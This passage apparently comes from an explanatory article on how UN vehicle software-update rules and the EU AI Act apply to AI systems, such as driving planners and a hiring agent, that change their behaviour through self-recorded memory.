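The regulation less clearly covers a record that the car writes for itself. The car receives no update package, and the rule on changing identification numbers refers to software that the manufacturer modifies. A manufacturer could argue that such entries are part of normal operation, like a car's record of its own fuel use. An authority could reply that the manufacturer designed the car to change its own driving and remains responsible for the result. The second view fits the regulation's purpose better, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid assessing changes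 by having each car make them itself.

The regulation also requires that the previous state can be restored if an update fails or stops partway, according to UL, a testing company. This requirement concerns installation, so the operator needs its own rule for when to roll back a memory that installs correctly but makes the planner drive badly.

These provisions are still changing. In September 2026 a UN working party adopted amendments on software identification and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

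### The EU AI Act and its limited reach

The EU AI Act addresses AI systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk learning systems to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This risk closely resembles that of a planner copying its own mistakes.

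The Act doesn't say whether a system with fixed weights and a growing memory "continues to learn". A system that saves its own experience probably does, because the Act describes adaptiveness in terms of behaviour that changes during use and doesn't mention weights. In that case, a provider could document in advance which kinds of record the memory may accept, how many replays each release must pass and what would trigger a rollback. If engineers choose every entry, the changes look more like ordinary updates, and it is less clear that the exception for learning systems applies.

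Most of this doesn't apply directly to cars. Article 2 exempts products under certain older EU laws, including those on motor vehicles, from nearly all of the Act. Instead, the European Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, include the one on feedback loops. The exception for planned changes is outside that range, in Article 43. The Commission could adopt the same idea for vehicles, but on this reading the Act doesn't require it to.

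The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They cover safety management, the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use, and what the European Commission calls "validation results from virtual toolchains", meaning simulation. A manufacturer that relied on replay would therefore have to show that its simulator was credible. A 2026 Commission amendment extends these rules to more kinds of vehicle and brings their definitions closer to the UN's.

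A language-model agent that screens job applications has no such exemption. If it retrieved its own past decisions as examples for new applicants, its provider would have to guard against feedback loops under Article 15, and could use Article 43 to plan in advance how its memory would grow.
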